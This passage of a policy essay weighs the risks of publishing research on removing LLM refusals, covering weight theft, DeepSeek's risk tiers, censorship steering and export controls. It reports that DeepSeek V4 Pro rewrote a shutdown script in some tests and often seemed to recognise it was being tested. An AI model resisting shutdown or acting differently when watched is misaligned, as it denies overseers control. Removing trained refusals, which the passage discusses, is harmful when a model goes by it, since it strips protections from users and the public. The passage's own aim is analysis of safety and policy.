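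Someone who has stolen the weights could use much more of the map. The company's filters and monitoring no longer apply, so the thief has in effect an open-weight model, protected only by its trained refusals. A state that can steal a leading model's weights can presumably also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so for an ordinary model the map would probably save only a little work. It would save more if the developer had disguised the refusal signal, as Truong tried to do with aliases, because that defence works only if the attacker looks in the wrong place.

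A company that retrains its model may also make an old map of the model's refusal direction inaccurate, because fine-tuning shifts that direction. An attacker who knows the general result still knows what to look for in the new version.

Using the terms that Bucknall and colleagues used for their four areas, one might rate the two kinds of finding as follows:

| Risk | Published refusal direction | Map of one unreleased model's safeguards |
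|---|---|---|
| Advancing the frontier | Minimal | Minimal |
| Advancing the rival | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposing sensitive information | Minimal | Moderate or higher |
| Openings for harm | Moderate, mainly through third parties | Moderate or higher, mainly through whoever holds the weights |

These ratings are also inferences. They suggest that the usual worry about helping a rival applies much more to the map than to the paper Arditi and colleagues published.

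### The exposure of Chinese models

Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that most leading Chinese models are open-weight. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to test the August version of its V4 Pro model, and agreed not to review or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) rated this version much safer than the April one. But when the testers used jailbreaks adapted to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk.

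Filters around the model, which do not come with the weights, improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. The filters mattered in another test too. Without them, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with them. (The testers advise caution about this result, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.)

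Concordia AI had access to the model only through DeepSeek's online service, so it measured how well the refusals resist clever prompts, not how well they survive changes to the weights. Refusals disappeared from the Chinese model on Prime Intellect's machines, which suggests that they would hold up much worse against changes to the weights than against clever prompts.

Chinese developers have a strong practical interest in research on making refusals hard to remove, partly because their model's name will be in the news reports if someone uses a copy with its safeguards removed in an attack. The Chinese government shares this interest, but it also wants models to refuse some requests that Americans would want them to answer.

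### Refusal and political censorship

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) used the same kind of method to study political censorship in three DeepSeek models. DeepSeek had made them by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Cyberey and Evans gave each model 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones, and 1,455 that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to, such as questions about Taiwan or criticism of political leaders.

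The models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. On sensitive questions, they often left the reasoning blank and went straight to the answer, which the researchers call "thought suppression". The table shows how often the models refused or skipped their reasoning, in percent:

| Model size (parameters) | Refused, harmful | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, sensitive |
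|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7 | 25 | 2 | 60 |
| 7 billion | 23 | 32 | 5 | 75 |
| 32 billion | 26 | 44 | 3 | 75 |

All three models refused about 2 percent of the harmless requests. The largest model answered about a third of the sensitive questions without reasoning or refusing. These answers often followed the government's position, so counting only refusals would miss much of the censorship.

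Cyberey and Evans conclude that the developer seems to have prioritized political sensitivity over safety. The refusal figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because some of the sensitive questions came from a collection that kept questions an earlier Qwen model had refused. A related model was likely to refuse many of them too. The harmful requests were not selected this way. The gap in skipped reasoning is stronger evidence, because it is far larger and nobody had selected the questions for whether a model would skip its reasoning.

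The researchers then found a direction for thought suppression in the 7-billion-parameter model. Weakening it made the model reason again, and strengthening it made the model skip its reasoning more often. With the direction weakened, the model explained why the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject in China, so it already had the information. On Taiwan, the model went from repeating the official One-China principle to acknowledging that the issue is complex, and with a stronger adjustment it said that Taiwan is an independent nation. That last answer may be due more to the strength of the adjustment than to anything the model had learned.

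The team found a direction running from compliance to refusal in eight other models from American and Chinese companies. They could use it to make most of the models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They note that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values, and that both a dissident and a criminal could use their method. They still wanted the knowledge published, because companies and governments might otherwise keep it to themselves and misuse it.

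A method that makes refusals harder to remove protects any refusal the developer has trained into the model. INSEP, for example, could in principle protect a refusal to discuss Tiananmen as well as a refusal to help with nerve gas. Beijing might value both uses, while Washington would want Chinese models to have only the second. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* reports that an American government evaluation has already listed censorship beside security among the risks of DeepSeek's models. A ready-made filter that removes weapons research from training data would be less of a problem, because it covers only a subject that both governments want to keep from terrorists.

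Durable refusals may have less political value inside China than they seem to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models. To reach many people, a dissident would have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and running the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Durable refusals might matter more abroad, where a model that avoids certain subjects could influence users whom the Chinese government cannot monitor as closely.

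### What Chinese developers and authorities do

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, so a model may be available online but never downloadable. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It puts each model into one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

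A model in the lowest tier is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it under its standard procedures. A model in the middle tier at least matches the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed models. Before releasing its weights, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks, and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. If a model matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek can release its weights only if it has documented a margin of safety in that analysis.

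The lowest tier relies on much the same reasoning as Arditi and colleagues' claim of "no new risk". Releasing a model should add little danger if a more dangerous one is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies too, since every company could use the same argument. DeepSeek's rule partly answers this objection, because a model more dangerous than any already public falls into a higher tier and gets closer review.

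The policy also requires what DeepSeek calls guardrail-free testing. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, an article in the Beijing News, the company will switch off the protections in its online service and test the model again, to approximate what outsiders receive. This is a sensible test that would catch a model whose good behaviour depended on filters. But it leaves the trained refusals in place, so it does not show what someone could have a few days after downloading the model, once they had removed those refusals. None of the published accounts of the policy describes a test on a model with its refusals removed.

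The omission matters because DeepSeek also asks whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. 赵 lists this among three questions the evaluators must answer, along with what the model can do and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Refusal is the part of a model's inclinations that people remove, so if the evaluators lower their risk estimate because a model is unwilling, the estimate holds only for unaltered copies.

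A developer can run the missing test of what its model can do once its safeguards are removed. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight models in 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. Concordia AI ran a more limited check, searching its records for cases in which V4 Pro had refused a task meant to measure the model's abilities. A tester who counts such refusals as failures will underestimate what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards.

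Parts of DeepSeek's policy could still encourage sturdier safeguards. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for models in the middle tier, the company will give preference to measures that keep working after release. Such measures could include filtered training data or a refusal that survives fine-tuning, but not a filter on the company's own servers. The policy also covers the theft of a model's parameters. However, ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how strictly the company applies its rules.

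DeepSeek defines what it must avoid partly by referring to the red lines in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This does not commit DeepSeek to testing models whose safeguards have been removed. Other Chinese companies have also brought in outsiders. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

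The authorities have been less specific. Many of China's leading experts worked on a separate national document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it may become a technical reference and a basis for later policy. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, and some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

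The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights. Webster infers that officials did not regard the risks of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable, and thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. That same summer, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep only future models from foreigners.

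### American policy on open weights

The American federal framework of August 2026 for testing advanced AI before release leaves out open-weight models. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones, and companies campaigned against this. An article in Tech Policy Press that month blamed the omission on the campaign, which it said went too far. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Given the evidence about models stripped of their safeguards, it is odd to test only closed models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after release.

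Congress has paid more attention to open weights, mainly out of concern about China. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. The committees found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track, because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from extracting abilities from American models, and that Beijing is using open releases to make other countries dependent on its technology.

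The chairmen's foreword discusses a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer judged the model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The chairmen warn that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for "a few thousand dollars in compute", far more than the $5 Arditi and colleagues estimated for a much smaller model in 2024. That price would deter a hobbyist, but not a criminal group or a company that planned to sell access.

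The committees' recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models businesses run, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. None covers helping Chinese developers make their safeguards harder to remove. Yet if the danger is that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model, Americans would benefit from a version that resisted this. An American alternative would have the same weakness unless its developer had found a way to prevent it.

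### What export controls can reach

Export controls work while someone still controls access to a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order was blunt, but it took effect because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

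Nobody can switch off a published model in that way. The Biden administration recognised this in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of certain closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

Supporters of open models add that controls on American developers could backfire. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, also doubts that restricting American companies would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere.

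The main American export regulations also generally do not cover information that is already public, or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A university researcher who works with a foreign partner may have to check the government's list of controlled items, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. But once a paper like the one on the refusal direction is public, anyone in China can lawfully read it.

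The export-control exemption for published research does not cover results that their owners mean to keep private. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and Americans generally need a licence to send a listed company any technology that the regulations cover. An American laboratory could therefore post a method for durable refusal on the internet, where Zhipu's engineers would find it, but might need a licence to send it to Zhipu in confidence so that Zhipu could fix its models.

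Something similar may have happened in biosecurity. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

### Who gains the most

A rival state probably gains the least from the refusal direction. It can train a model that never refuses, or pay engineers to fine-tune the refusals out of an existing one. It is too skilled to fall within Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". If it steals the weights of a closed model, the published method may save it some time, but stealing the weights is much harder than removing the refusals. A state that wants to censor can use the research to study how a model avoids a subject, or to make it avoid the subject more reliably, but Chinese models were avoiding censored subjects without help from this paper.

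Rival developers gain an explanation of why their models' refusals are fragile and several ideas for repairing them. They also suffer much of the harm, because they make many of the most popular models whose refusals people can remove. They could come to gain more than they lose if one of the defences works on a very large model and they adopt it. At the end of 2026, even DeepSeek's new policy did not clearly require anyone to check whether a model's refusals can be removed.

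Third parties who want a capable model without refusals, but lack the skill or patience to fine-tune one, gain the most. They don't need a government's support, and the automated software of November 2025 was made for people like them. They can also use a model against the country that built it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A Chinese bank would be no harder to reach with the same tool. The case shows what an attacker can do with a Chinese open-weight model, but not that removing refusals made the breach possible.
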